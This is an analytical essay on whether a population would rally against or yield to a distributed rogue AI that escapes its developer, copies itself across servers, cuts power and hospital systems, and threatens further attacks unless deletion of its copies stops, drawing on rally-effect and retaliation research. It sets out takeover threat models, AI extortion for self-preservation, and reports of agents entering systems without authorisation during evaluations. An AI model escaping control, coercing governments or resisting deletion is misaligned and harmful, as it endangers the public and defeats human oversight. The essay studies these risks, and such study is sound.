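# Would people still rally against an AI attacker that cannot be located or punished?

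## Rally effects, resolve and the case of an AI attacker

People under attack have often rallied behind their leaders and become less willing to give the attacker what it wants. Almost all the evidence about this reaction comes from attacks by states, armies and terrorist groups. Those attackers have territory, leaders or members that the other side can strike, while an AI system acting on its own might have none.

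Suppose such a system escapes the control of the company that trained it and copies itself onto rented and stolen servers in about thirty countries. In the second week of January it shuts down hospital records, card payments and part of the electricity grid across the United States. Several hundred people die, most of them in hospitals and unheated homes. The system then tells the White House and major newspapers that water-treatment plants will fail next unless governments stop deleting its copies and leave them the computers they run on. Engineers delete thousands of copies, but others replace them. The attacker has no capital to bomb and no leader to seize. Would Americans put up with more weeks of cold and closed pharmacies, or would they press their government to settle?

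The attacker in this scenario is a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside human control and against what its developers and users intended. It is also distributed, with many copies running on many machines, so no single shutdown stops it.

### The rally effect

A rally effect, short for "rally round the flag", is a brief rise in support for leaders and in national unity after an attack or crisis. The standard definition goes back to the political scientist John Mueller, whose *Presidential Popularity from Truman to Johnson* (1970) analysed some 300 Gallup polls on whether Americans approved of the president's handling of his job. He looked for events that interrupted the usual slow decline in approval. To count, an event had to be international, involve the United States and particularly the president directly, and be "specific, dramatic, and sharply focused".

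Tallman explains Mueller's reasons for such a narrow definition. International events tend to confront the nation as a whole, and the president's involvement leads people to expect him to act. Mueller left out anything that builds up gradually, and also domestic disasters, riots and scandals, because these "are at least as likely to exacerbate internal divisions as to soothe them".

An AI attack only partly fits this definition. A blackout with hundreds of deaths is dramatic enough, and a message to the White House involves the president. It is much less clear that the event is international, because in the scenario an American company built the system, some of the copies run in American data centres, and no foreign government ordered the attack. People could see it as something like an invasion, or as an industrial disaster with a negligent owner, and Mueller's reasoning predicts a rally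 only in the first case. A rally also seems to need a single focused event, which an AI that degraded services over many months without announcing itself might never produce.

The largest rally effect on record followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. George W. Bush's approval rating rose from 51% in the Gallup poll that ended on September 10 to 86% in the one that ended on September 15, and it reached 90% a week later. Hetherington and Nelson (2003), in *Anatomy of a Rally Effect*, put the previous record at 18 points, for George H. W. Bush at the start of the 1991 Gulf War. Much of the 2001 rise came from people who had not supported Bush. Approval among Democrats rose from 28% a month before the attacks to 84%, while 89% of Republicans had already approved, which left little room for an increase. Trust in the federal government more than doubled, from 30% in March to 64% two weeks after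 the attacks, although the government had just failed to prevent them. Georgarakis (2021), in *Anatomy of the Rally ’Round the Flag Effect*, calls this reward for failure the paradox that has occupied the field for almost fifty years. He also cites research finding that rallies after terrorist attacks were larger when more people died.

September 11 is a poor guide to ordinary crises, though. Murray (2017), in *The “Rally-'Round-the-Flag” Phenomenon and the Diversionary Use of Force*, reviews later studies that used complete lists of events instead of famous ones and found almost no effect. The average change was zero for American military deployments short of combat between 1950 and 1984, and 1.4 points across 41 international crises. Only wars and spectacular attacks consistently brought sizable rallies, and even wars may not do so reliably. *The myth of rally round the flag* (2026), a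 commentary in the Miami Herald, observed that the war with Iran had so far failed to bring one. The small averages across ordinary crises are good evidence that rallies are not automatic, but weak evidence against a rally in this scenario, which is similar in scale to the spectacular attacks.

Researchers disagree about what causes rallies, and the answer affects whether people would rally against an attacker nobody can reach. Some think people under threat identify with the nation and with the president as its symbol. Richard Brody, the main critic of that view, pointed to two seizures of American ships. Lyndon Johnson got no rally when North Korea took the *Pueblo* in 1968, yet Gerald Ford got one when Cambodia took the *Mayaguez* in 1975. Brody concluded that rallies depend on opposition politicians withholding criticism, which leaves the news with little of it to report. Hetherington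 and Nelson offer the simpler explanation that Ford sent Marines, while Johnson let the *Pueblo* remain captive.

If they are right, a president who has nobody to send Marines against is in Johnson's position. But Bush's approval reached 90% on September 22, about two weeks before the first American strikes on Afghanistan, so the expectation of a response can be enough to start a rally. Keeping a rally going is harder. Jimmy Carter's approval rose after Iranian militants took American hostages in 1979, then fell steeply as his efforts to free them kept failing. Brody's explanation gives a president facing a rogue AI another reason to worry, because opposition politicians could easily ask who had let a domestic company build it.

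### Resolve

Most of the literature is about approval, partly because approval is easy to poll. But the outcome of this scenario depends on resolve, the willingness to keep enduring losses rather than accept an attacker's demands. Resolve can outlast a rally effect or exist without much of one.

Pearl Harbor is the clearest example. Baum (2002), in *The Constituent Foundations of the Rally-Round-the-Flag Phenomenon*, notes that Japan's attack in December 1941 united a divided country in determination to defeat the aggressor, but Franklin Roosevelt's approval rose by only 12 points, about a third of Bush's gain. In Baum's theory, rallies come mostly from people who only slightly disapprove of the president, so a president who is already popular has few of them left to win over. If that explains Roosevelt's smaller gain, the 12 points reflect how many mild critics he had in 1941, not how long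 Americans were prepared to fight.

A rally with little resolve behind it is also possible. Mueller's list of rally events included summit meetings with the Soviet Union as well as military action, and he found that the public reacted to good and bad international news in about the same way. In Brody's later data, however, approval was as likely to fall as to rise after a summit. John F. Kennedy's approval reached its highest point after the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. People who rally to a president may support whatever he decides next. If he announced a settlement with the AI and the leaders of the other party endorsed it, his approval could rise even though the country had given in.

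A poll showing 80% approval in the week after an AI attack would therefore not show whether public resolve would last. Better evidence would be whether people still accepted electricity rationing in the sixth week, and what happened to the first politician who proposed a deal with the attacker.

### Four ways of being out of reach

Theorists of coercion distinguish punishment, hurting the other side until it gives in, from denial, showing the other side that it cannot win. The AI in the scenario uses punishment against a population. The political scientist Robert Pape compared twentieth-century air campaigns and found that this method seldom wins concessions. The population could respond with punishment, if it found something the AI stood to lose, or with denial, for instance by restoring power and payments so quickly that the next threat would have little effect.

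How much of this still applies depends on what people mean when they call an attacker impossible to locate or punish. The phrase covers four separate conditions, which past enemies have met to very different degrees.

Attribution, the work of establishing who carried out an attack, can take years. Anthrax letters killed five Americans in the autumn of 2001, and the FBI did not name its suspect, an army scientist, until 2008, after his death. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people with homemade bombs and stayed anonymous for nearly eighteen years. In 1995 he offered to give up terrorism if a major newspaper printed his long essay on industrial society. The *Washington Post* printed it, and he was identified after his brother recognised the ideas. An AI that wants something from a government runs a similar risk of exposure, because it has to communicate. But the government may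 not be able to tell whether the message is genuine, since a criminal gang could send the same one and sign it as a rogue AI.

American officials faced a mild form of the attribution problem in November 2026. Within five days, Microsoft's services failed, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures nationwide for nearly five hours, and both JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had outages. *US Outages 2026* (Outlook India, 2026) cites a Reuters count of more than 18,000 cancelled flights. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, said he was 98% certain that this was not a cyberattack, partly because officials saw no suspicious network traffic and "No one's out there taking claims for it" (Hindustan Times, *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages*, 2026). In the same interview, he repeated an unnamed expert's theory that advanced AI was overwhelming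 older software, but gave no technical evidence for it. Investigators of the flight stoppage were looking at the installation of a router. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026), citing the *Washington Sun*, reports that bank executives and National Security Agency sources gave Congress yet another explanation, that organisations had rushed out too many software patches at once because they feared AI-assisted hackers.

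No evidence has emerged of an attack that week, but the public heard several incompatible explanations within days, including one from a cabinet member who blamed AI. A real attack by an AI that made no demand could look much the same at first, and people would have no agreed enemy to resist.

In other cases people know who the attacker is but cannot find him. Osama bin Laden stayed hidden for most of the decade between September 11 and his death in May 2011. But the Taliban government that sheltered him was easy to find, and the United States began bombing Afghanistan less than a month after the attacks. This seriously limits the 2001 rally as evidence about an AI attacker, because Americans were rallying against a hidden man whose protectors could be located and punished. A distributed AI has no such protectors, only the machines it runs on, and their owners may not know it is there.

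An enemy can also be easy to find but impossible to destroy. Rivals of a state with a large nuclear arsenal could not destroy it without expecting to be destroyed themselves. North Vietnam could not destroy the United States either, because it had no means of striking American cities while American aircraft bombed its own. It could still punish the United States by shooting down aircraft and killing soldiers, and those losses mattered to the American government. An AI would be in a similar position if engineers knew which data centres held its copies but new copies appeared faster than they could delete the old ones, or if switching off the data centres would end the attack but also shut down the hospitals that depend on them.

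The remaining condition, that the attacker has nothing it minds losing, is the hardest to match from history. The nineteen hijackers of September 11 had accepted death, and no threat of retaliation could have stopped them once they were on board, but al-Qaeda, which sent them, had leaders and training camps that it wanted to keep. An epidemic has nothing to lose, and people fight epidemics anyway, but an epidemic makes no demands. The AI in the scenario demands that governments leave its copies alone, so it would lose something it cares about if they were deleted. More generally, a system that bargains has an aim, and an opponent who can obstruct that aim has a form of leverage even if the system is indifferent to being switched off. An AI that practises extortion but has nothing it minds losing may be rarer than readers would expect from the phrase "cannot be punished".

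Past enemies have met one or two of the first three conditions, and they have nearly always had a sponsor, host or comrade within reach. There is little historical evidence about an attacker that meets several conditions at once and has no such associates.

### What AI systems had done by December 2026

No AI system is publicly known to have attacked a population to force it to meet a demand. The nearest events are those listed in the Tom's Guide article *AI agents are going rogue* (2026), in which models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic entered real computer systems without authorisation during research or tests. In the best-known case, in July, roughly 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to do well in a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI reported that Hugging Face's services remained available, and the published accounts mention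 no threat or demand.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told an audience in November that significant losses of control were already happening. "So far they’re occurring in cyberspace", he said, adding that financial markets could easily be next (*‘Significant loss of control’*, Hindustan Times). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had gone further in September. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked machines) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (*Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, IBTimes UK, 2026). This is a forecast from the head of a company that builds such systems, and by December only the first few months of the period had passed. The botnet he describes would count as a distributed AI, but he warned only of damage and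 did not say whether such a swarm would make any demands.

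## Three answers: resolve fails, resolve holds, or anger turns on someone else

Few authors have asked what a population would do if attacked by an AI it could not reach. Writers on AI risk have mostly argued about whether such an AI could win, and about whether a smaller disaster would lead to regulation. Political scientists have studied populations attacked by other humans. The three answers therefore include both claims made by named authors and claims reconstructed from one of these two bodies of work.

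The three answers lead to very different situations by the sixth week of the January scenario. If resolve fails, Americans who backed the president in the first days are pressing him to stop deleting the AI's copies. If resolve holds, they put up with rationed electricity and refuse to give in. If anger turns on someone else, crowds have gathered outside the developer's offices and Congress is arguing about whether a foreign government was behind the attack.

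### Resolve fails

Civilians in bombed cities have often had an army still fighting for them and some idea of how the war could end. Londoners in 1940 knew that British aircraft were bombing Germany, and they could hope that the United States would join the war. On the pessimistic view, such knowledge and hope sustained people's resolve, and the victims of an AI attack would have neither.

1. Populations that held out under past attacks could hurt the attacker in return.
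2. They also had a path to victory, meaning a course of action that they believed could end the threat on acceptable terms.
3. These two beliefs sustained their resolve, and anger or pride would have faded without them.
4. A distributed AI is not a targetable enemy, meaning one that people can locate and then hurt, capture or destroy.
5. People can see no path to victory over an attacker whose copies come back faster than engineers delete them.

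Conclusion: once the first anger has passed, resolve gives way and people press their government to accept the AI's demands.

The claims about past populations are inferred from research on war, some of which finds that the public accepts casualties more readily when it expects to win. The claims about the AI come more directly from Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, who described how a takeover might happen in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said an AI could spread "seed AIs" that people could never exterminate, and could threaten mutually assured destruction with biological weapons. That threat matters even if the seed AIs could be exterminated, because a government that had found most of the copies might still not dare to delete them.

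Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), go further. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that once a rogue superintelligence exists as an opponent, "humanity has essentially already lost". They argue that a system able to kill everyone would not make clumsy mistakes that let a few heroes shut it down at the last second.

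That claim is about who would win, not whether people would give in. A population can fight on without knowing that it has lost, or surrender in a war it could have won. The claim also fits the January scenario badly, because an AI that could defeat humanity outright would have little need to ask governments to stop deleting its copies. The pessimistic answer is more plausible for an AI that is too weak to win outright but too widely spread to remove.

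Such an AI could be formidable without being smarter than people. Suppose training a system that can do any job a person can do at a computer takes 10^30 calculations, and running one copy takes 10^14 calculations per second. The hardware that trained the system could run about 300 million copies for a year, nearly the population of the United States. Both inputs are guesses, but even if the result is a hundred times too high, three million copies would still outnumber the American armed forces, including reserves. A rogue AI on rented and stolen servers would start with much less hardware than its developer, though it could earn money and rent more.

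### Resolve holds

Rebellions can begin suddenly, when enough people see a chance of success, and a large group of AIs might turn on humans in the same way. An optimist could reply that humans can also start fighting very quickly, and would have fewer competing interests than the parties to a civil war.

1. An AI takeover would be bad for almost everyone, including the officials, soldiers and business owners whose help an attacker usually needs.
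2. A rogue AI therefore has no faction to buy off, whereas a rebel army can promise its supporters a share of power.
3. The first rogue AI to attack will probably be one that overestimates its chances, so its attack will be clumsy and will at least partly fail.
4. A clumsy attack teaches people that the danger is real and also that they can beat it.
5. Giving in would let the AI copy itself without interference, which would make its next demand harder to refuse.

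Conclusion: people refuse the demands, and states that are otherwise rivals work together against the AI.

The points about shared interests and clumsy attacks come from informal debate among people who write about AI risk, while the point about giving in is a reconstruction that applies to most kinds of extortion. Even sympathetic participants in that debate concede that a few people might welcome humanity's destruction and that humanity's record of coordinating on global problems is far from flawless.

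The expectation that the first attack will be clumsy rests on simple statistics. Suppose a thousand rogue AIs are each secretly estimating how many years they need to prepare before they can win. The right answer is ten years, and their estimates form a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of two years. The AI with the lowest estimate attacks first, and the lowest of a thousand will typically be about three and a half years. With only ten AIs it will be about seven years, and with three a little over eight.

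The argument works only if there are many AIs that make independent mistakes. Copies of a single model might all make the same estimate, in which case a thousand copies would count as one AI. The argument also fails if AI improves so fast that a much more capable system is ready before the overconfident early ones act.

Shulman's scenario raises a problem for the claim that an AI has no faction to buy off. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described several methods an AI could use, including offering technology and other advantages to countries that collaborate. A takeover could eventually be bad for every country and still look like a good deal to one government in the short term. The same goes for individuals. Collaborators might help the AI for pay, from fear, from conviction or without knowing it, and only those who help from conviction have to want it to win.

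### Would people learn the right lesson from a clumsy attack?

Writers on AI risk use the term "warning shot" for a smaller disaster or near miss that alarms people while they can still respond. They disagree about whether such an event would unite anyone. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore (2025) argues that by default it would end in "confusion, misattribution, or normalizing the tragedy". She founded PauseAI US, which campaigns to pause development of the most capable AI, so she has no wish to play down the danger.

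She imagines an AI that runs the machines in intensive care units and decides that costs and suffering would be lowest if the patients were dead. Several thousand die. The news comes out one hospital at a time, with different explanations, such as a power cut or a faulty firmware update. One family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has moved on, and some of those still paying attention are debating whether doctors should have kept the patients alive at all.

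In Elmore's view, a warning shot works only if people already know that such an event would show AI to be dangerous. They must also recognise it quickly, and it must point them to an appropriate next step. Other writers added conditions in 2026. The event should surprise people, and it should be sudden because people get used to harm that builds up slowly. People must attribute it to AI, and it must cause a backlash against AI development rather than enthusiasm for more of it.

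Public reaction to two cyberattacks by humans depended heavily on what people noticed. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security profession. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, a fuel supplier in the southeastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House became involved. The company paid a $4.4 million ransom.

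The January attack would meet these conditions fairly well. It is sudden, and people would certainly notice it. Experts have warned about attacks on the grid for many years, so the surprise would have to come from the attack's scale or the attacker's identity. Attribution should be easier than in Elmore's hospitals, because this AI writes to the White House, while hers never announces itself. Officials would still have to confirm that the message was genuine.

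Backlash is harder to predict. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon, and AI companies that respond by arguing they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. Companies could easily make the same argument about defending the power grid. Someone who wants AI development to stop would see the attack as a wasted warning, but this response need not mean that resolve has failed, because people who demand better defensive AI are still refusing to settle with the attacker.

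The same difference limits the argument from COVID-19. *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) used the pandemic to cast doubt on how well governments would respond to a warning about AI. The book's website adds that in August 2025 researchers were still making viruses more lethal or contagious in laboratories, largely without restriction, although scientists had not ruled out a laboratory leak as the origin of the pandemic. This is decent evidence that governments can fail to prevent a second disaster after living through a first, but much weaker evidence about surrender, because nobody could have settled with a virus.

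Some readers who replied to Elmore were more hopeful. One pointed to political science research on "focusing events", sudden shocks that open a window for new policies. Another suggested keeping proposals ready for such a moment. Both ideas assume that the public sees the same event. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* (2026) disputes this, arguing that political groups now live in separate realities that their own algorithms select for them. The competing explanations of the November 2026 outages are a small example. People who agree that something terrible has happened but disagree about its cause can direct their anger at several targets.

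### Anger turns on people within reach

The third answer, that anger turns on someone else, starts from the philosopher John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). Danaher argues that people who suffer harm look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment. As robots act more independently, they will cause more of the harm, but they lack the moral capacities that would make them proper objects of blame. Their makers often won't deserve the full blame either, if they could not have foreseen what the robots would do. Danaher calls this mismatch between the desire to punish and the lack of a deserving target a retribution gap. He worries, among other things, that people will blame scapegoats instead.

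Applied to an attack on a population, the argument runs as follows.

1. People who suffer serious harm look for someone who deserves punishment.
2. Deleting copies of an AI does not satisfy that wish.
3. Several groups within reach have some connection with the attack. Developers built the AI, governments allowed it, rival states may have helped it, and fellow citizens may be working for it.
4. People who already opposed one of these groups will use the attack against it.
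5. A country that is busy punishing these people has less unity and effort left for resisting the AI.

The conclusion is that much of the anger becomes displaced blame (anger and retaliation directed at someone within reach instead of the attacker), and that the attack divides the population more than it unites it.

Danaher fully accepts the first premise and comes close to the second. He predicts that people will look past a misbehaving robot to its manufacturers and programmers, and he compares this with the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, when banks were fined but the public still called for individual bankers to be punished. The claim about old opponents is a reconstruction from an example on the website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. In that example, the United States toppled the largely unrelated government of Iraq after September 11 because some officials already wanted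 to and the attacks gave them an excuse. The claim that punishing people at home uses up unity is also a reconstruction, and no named author defends it here.

AI developers would be an obvious target. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes the technology journalist Brian Merchant on the narrative that billionaire AI executives are uniquely powerful and almost unaccountable to democratic control, which appeals well beyond people who worry about superintelligence. An attack by one of their products would fit that narrative. Some of the blame might be deserved, such as if a company had ignored warnings that its system could escape. It would still be displaced in this report's sense, because punishing the company would not affect the copies running the attack.

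The weakest point may be the assumption that people cannot be satisfied with hating a machine. Danaher considers this objection, citing a 2006 experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy, and other research in which people assigned more responsibility to robots that looked more human. His examples are mostly everyday machines, such as self-driving cars, and he leaves military cases aside. An AI that writes threatening letters and chooses its targets behaves much more like a human enemy than a faulty car does. People might well keep their hatred directed at such an AI even if they could not punish it.

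Anger can also turn on someone else whether resolve holds or fails. Americans could prosecute the developer while either refusing the AI's every demand and continuing to delete its copies, or settling with the AI. Displaced blame is a separate answer only if the search for someone to punish damages the effort against the AI. It could even help. The website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book suggests that politicians might use a minor AI catastrophe to win a ban on superintelligence, much as others used September 11 to invade Iraq. Such a ban might prevent a later attack, but it would not remove the copies already at large.

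### Five questions on which the answers part

The three answers differ on five questions, and evidence on some of these would count against two answers at once. For example, if engineers could cut a distributed AI off from most of its computers, people would have a way to win and less reason to look for someone else to blame. The predictions in the table follow from the premises above, and most are reconstructions.

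| Question | Resolve fails | Resolve holds | Anger turns on people within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does resolve need an enemy who can be hit? | Yes. Support for resistance falls once people see that they cannot hit back. | No. People resist because of what they would lose by giving in. | People need someone to punish, but it does not have to be the attacker. |
| Does resolve need a path to victory? | Yes, and leaders cannot offer one that people believe. | It helps, and the AI's early mistakes provide one. | Blame at home grows as hope of beating the AI fades. |
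| Is a distributed AI really out of reach? | Yes. New copies appear faster than engineers can delete the old ones. | Only partly. States that cooperate can find copies and take away their computers. | It is harder to reach than the people connected with it. |
| What does dependence on the attacked systems do? | Hardship soon makes the AI's demands look cheap. | People ration, repair and find substitutes, as they have in wars. | People turn on the companies and officials who made them dependent. |
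| What would human helpers of the AI change? | They make resistance look hopeless and bargaining look normal. | Few people help, and anger at those few strengthens unity. | Suspicion spreads from real collaborators to innocent people. |

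## Does resolve need an enemy who can be hit?

The pessimistic answer assumes that people endure attacks partly because they can hurt the attacker in return. Researchers have rarely tested this directly. They have studied anger, the emotion most closely tied to hitting back, and asked people whether they want to retaliate when nobody is sure who attacked. The COVID-19 pandemic and the German V-2 rocket attacks of 1944–45 give more direct evidence about endurance.

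### Anger, anxiety and blame

Psychologists long explained the rally effect by anxiety, with frightened people attaching themselves to whoever can protect them. Alan Lambert, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, thought anger was a better explanation. WashU's *Anger drives support for wartime presidents* describes four experiments in which he and his colleagues tried to separate the two emotions.

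Lambert's team asked 136 college students about George W. Bush, his war policies and conservative causes. Some students then watched eight minutes of a CNN documentary about September 11, while others solved anagrams. The film made its viewers angrier, and most of them became more favourable to Bush and his military policies, including many who had initially disliked both. Their opinions on abortion and school prayer did not change. When the researchers separated the emotions statistically, anger was associated with more support for the president and anxiety with somewhat less. Lambert's explanation is that war is risky and anxious people avoid risks.

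In a later experiment, participants recalled something from their own lives that still made them angry, such as a lost job or a fight with a sports coach. They too became more supportive of military action. Anger can evidently raise support for force even when the force won't be used against the person who caused the anger, which casts doubt on the claim that people rally only if they can hit their attacker.

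Lambert says that a person who has been kicked looks for a way to kick back, and that when the whole country has been kicked, people look to the president to do it for them. A president who cannot find or punish the attacker might then disappoint them. But the experiments measured attitudes within minutes of making people angry, so they provide little evidence of when the disappointment would set in.

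Lambert and Fade Eadeh of Seattle University later ran three more experiments with over 2,000 participants, who read about terrorism or wrote about what made them angry or afraid. WashU's *Research shows anger, not fear, shifts political beliefs* (2025) reports that anger again explained the change in attitudes, and again only on issues related to the threat. Eadeh had earlier found that anger about threats to health care or the environment moved people towards liberal policies, because they saw liberals as more capable in those areas. So anger does not always make people more hawkish. After an AI attack, it could lead them to favour whichever politicians seemed to understand AI, whether those politicians wanted to fight the system or negotiate with it.

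*Can you have it both ways?* (Pischedda, Cheon and Moller, 2024) reviews experiments in which anger made people feel certain and want to blame someone who could then face retaliation, while fear made them less certain and more careful with information. Anger also tends to come with a sense of control, which an attacker no one can reach would weaken, so an AI attack could leave people more frightened than angry. If Lambert is right about anxiety and risk, their preferences would then depend on whether it looked riskier to delete more copies, which could lead to the threatened failure of the water plants, or to leave the copies alone.

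### Retaliation against an uncertain attacker

Cyberattacks are the closest thing to an AI attack that survey researchers have studied in any depth, because victims often cannot tell who launched them. For *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2021), Shandler, Gross and colleagues recruited 2,028 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel, 1,848 of them for the main experiment. Most of these watched a realistic news report about an attack on a railway. In one version, a cyberattack derailed a train, killing seven passengers and critically injuring ten. In another, a cyberattack stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. Neither report identified the attacker. Other groups saw reports of the same damage done by conventional means, and a control group saw no report.

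Participants then rated their support for cyber strikes and missile strikes on a scale from 1 to 6. The deadly cyberattack produced as much support for retaliation as the deadly conventional attack. Support after the cyber theft was about 0.4 points lower, a modest difference given that each step to the right on a seven-step scale of political views added 0.2 to 0.3 points. Anger accounted for about 0.1 points of support after both cyber and conventional attacks, but anxiety and perceived threat did not explain the link between the attacks and support for retaliation.

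So people will support retaliation against an attacker whom nobody has identified, at least if it has killed someone. The January attack, which kills several hundred, meets that condition. But the experiment is weaker evidence than it appears, because the control group, which had seen no attack, wanted retaliation as much as the people who had watched reports of fatal attacks. A follow-up with 737 people indicated that the control group had imagined an attack with many deaths. Americans' answers also barely varied between the reports.

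The wording of the questions is a larger problem for the AI case. One question was about missile strikes against "military targets of the attacker", which makes sense only if the attacker has some. Participants probably pictured a state or a terrorist group. Shandler and colleagues suggest that Israelis may have reacted more distinctly because they could more easily imagine whom to retaliate against. No participant had to say what they would support against an attacker that consists of software on other people's servers.

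Support for retaliation falls when people are told that the attacker's identity is uncertain. For *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), Eric Jardine, Nathaniel Porter and Ryan Shandler asked 2,025 Americans to choose between pairs of scenarios. In one scenario, intelligence agencies might be 70% certain that China was behind a cyberattack, and in the other, 40% certain that it was the United Kingdom. Respondents supported retaliation less when certainty was lower, but they gave rivals less benefit of the doubt than allies. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* puts the threshold for public support of a response at about 60% certainty, though this shifted with the suspect.

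A rogue AI is neither an ally nor a rival, and people would have no settled opinion of it. They might judge it by their opinion of the country that built it. In the January scenario that country is the United States, so many Americans could want stronger proof than they would if a Chinese system had done the same damage.

In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) varied the type of attack, the damage, how long the attack went undiscovered and the certainty about who was responsible. Late discovery and uncertain attribution lowered support for retaliation the most, for physical attacks as well as cyberattacks. The amount of damage made no clear difference, which is hard to reconcile with the railway experiment, where deaths mattered a good deal. Whichever result is right about damage, slow and unannounced harm from an AI would lead to less demand for retaliation than the January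 attack.

People may even hesitate to call such an attack "terrorism". In *Public Opinion and Cyberterrorism*, Shandler, Kostyuk and Oppenheimer (2023) showed randomly assembled descriptions of attacks to 3,036 people in the same three countries and found them reluctant to use the label when the attacker was unknown. The label matters because it tends to increase fear and anger and gives governments access to stronger powers. A denial could delay agreement further. *Denying the Obvious*, a study of covert action, found that some people believe an adversary's denial, which can make it harder to rally the public behind a response. In the January scenario, the AI claims responsibility for the attack, but the company that built it would have strong reasons to call the message a hoax.

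Being able to reach an enemy does not guarantee that people will want to hit it hard, either. In the SolarWinds breach of 2020, hackers whom American officials linked to Russia entered the networks of federal agencies. The Chicago Council's *SolarWinds Breach* found that 75% of Americans supported further sanctions on Russia and 44% supported cyberattacks on its government's computers, but only 10% supported air strikes on Russian military targets. The United States could have bombed many targets in Russia, but the breach had killed no one and Americans did not want to start a war with a nuclear power.

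### Certainty without proof

Uncertainty about who attacked may bother victims less than these surveys imply. When cyberattacks hit Estonia in 2007, its leaders accused Russia, while officials from other NATO countries held back. After unclaimed attacks on oil tankers in the Gulf of Oman in 2019, the American government blamed Iran, but Japan and Germany thought the evidence was too thin. Pischedda and colleagues argue that differences in secret intelligence cannot easily explain such disagreements between close allies. They propose instead that victims are angrier, and that anger leads them to assign blame despite gaps in the evidence.

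In one experiment, 402 American adults read about a fictional terrorist attack with hundreds of casualties, either in their own country or abroad. Intelligence agencies and the media suspected a group called the Sons of Freedom, which claimed the attack in some versions and stayed silent in others. When nobody claimed the attack, 51% of those who read about an attack on their own country were at least somewhat confident that the group was guilty, compared with 34% of those who read about an attack abroad. The gap disappeared when the group claimed responsibility. Anger was the main feeling for 33% of the people whose country was attacked and 20% of the others, and it explained about a quarter of the difference in confidence.

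Each version had only about 100 readers, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger than 17 points. The experiment also supplied a plausible suspect. Pischedda and colleagues concede that anger may not produce certainty when there is no suspect, though they think this is rare because there is usually a short list of suspects. After an AI attack, that list would include the AI, at least one company and several governments.

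Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, gave 735 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, a scenario in which someone attacks American forces in Somalia. When the attackers were insurgents with no named sponsor, 58% of cadets guessed that a state was backing them, most often Iran, followed by China. But only 8% wanted to retaliate against the state they suspected, while 72% chose the insurgents. The cadets often said they wanted to deter further attacks without starting a bigger war.

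The insurgents in that scenario could be hit, which may be why so few cadets chose to target the suspected sponsor. The cadets might have shown less restraint if the insurgents had been out of reach, but the experiment did not test that. Governments have sometimes preferred to wait. After a boat packed with explosives struck the destroyer USS *Cole* in Yemen in 2000, American officials suspected al-Qaeda, but neither Bill Clinton nor George W. Bush retaliated, because they lacked firm evidence of who was responsible.

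After an AI attack, the most likely outcome is that the American public quickly becomes sure of a culprit and allied governments do not. The public's certainty would be enough for a rally at home. Joint action could be harder, though, because a distributed AI has copies in countries that were not attacked and may not be convinced by the evidence.

### Wanting revenge and bearing costs

All these experiments measure what people want to do to an attacker, not how much harm they will endure before giving in. The same person can call for missile strikes in the first week and a settlement in the sixth, or can think retaliation pointless and still refuse to give in. None of the participants lost electricity or went without medicine while answering, and none of the attackers offered to stop in exchange for concessions.

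The gap is smaller in the January scenario than in most conflicts, because the AI demands that governments stop deleting its copies, and deleting them is the main way both to hit back and to refuse its demand. If a survey on the first weekend found a large majority for deletion, it would therefore measure something close to resolve, though only for the day it was taken.

The experiments therefore apply best to the start of the crisis. They indicate that people would probably be angry and care about the deaths, and that many would name a culprit before investigators did. Populations that had to keep going without an enemy to punish are better evidence of whether people can do so.

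### The pandemic rally

Several governments had large rallies in public support during the Covid-19 pandemic, although WashU had reported ten years earlier that rallies belong to military conflicts. Based on the experiments on anger, it said that even a quick solution to the Gulf of Mexico oil spill would probably not bring Barack Obama a lasting rise in approval.

In Germany, satisfaction with the federal government rose from 35% in early March 2020 to 63% in early April, according to the ARD-DeutschlandTrend poll. In Australia, satisfaction with Prime Minister Scott Morrison rose from 41% to 61% over about three weeks, according to Newspoll. These rises are large even compared with Bush's after September 11, though asking whether people are satisfied with a government is not quite the same as asking whether they approve of a president.

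Other leaders gained little. Donald Trump's approval in Gallup polls rose from 44% in early March to 49% later that month, then fell back to 43% by mid-April. It recovered to 49% for a few weeks, then fell to 39% in early June, after the police killing of George Floyd. Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil and Shinzo Abe in Japan got no comparable rise. The rallies also faded at different speeds. Morrison's rating stayed above 60% into early 2021, while the German government had lost most of its gain by that spring.

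These increases are evidence that anger at an enemy is not the only source of rallies. The political scientist Dominik Schraff studied Dutch people surveyed as the first wave grew and found that their trust in political institutions rose with the number of infections, more than in response to the lockdown. He described frightened citizens as clinging to institutions like a lifebuoy. His explanation is much closer to the older anxiety theory than to Lambert's. Both theories can be right if anger produces support for force and fear produces support for whoever is organising the hospitals.

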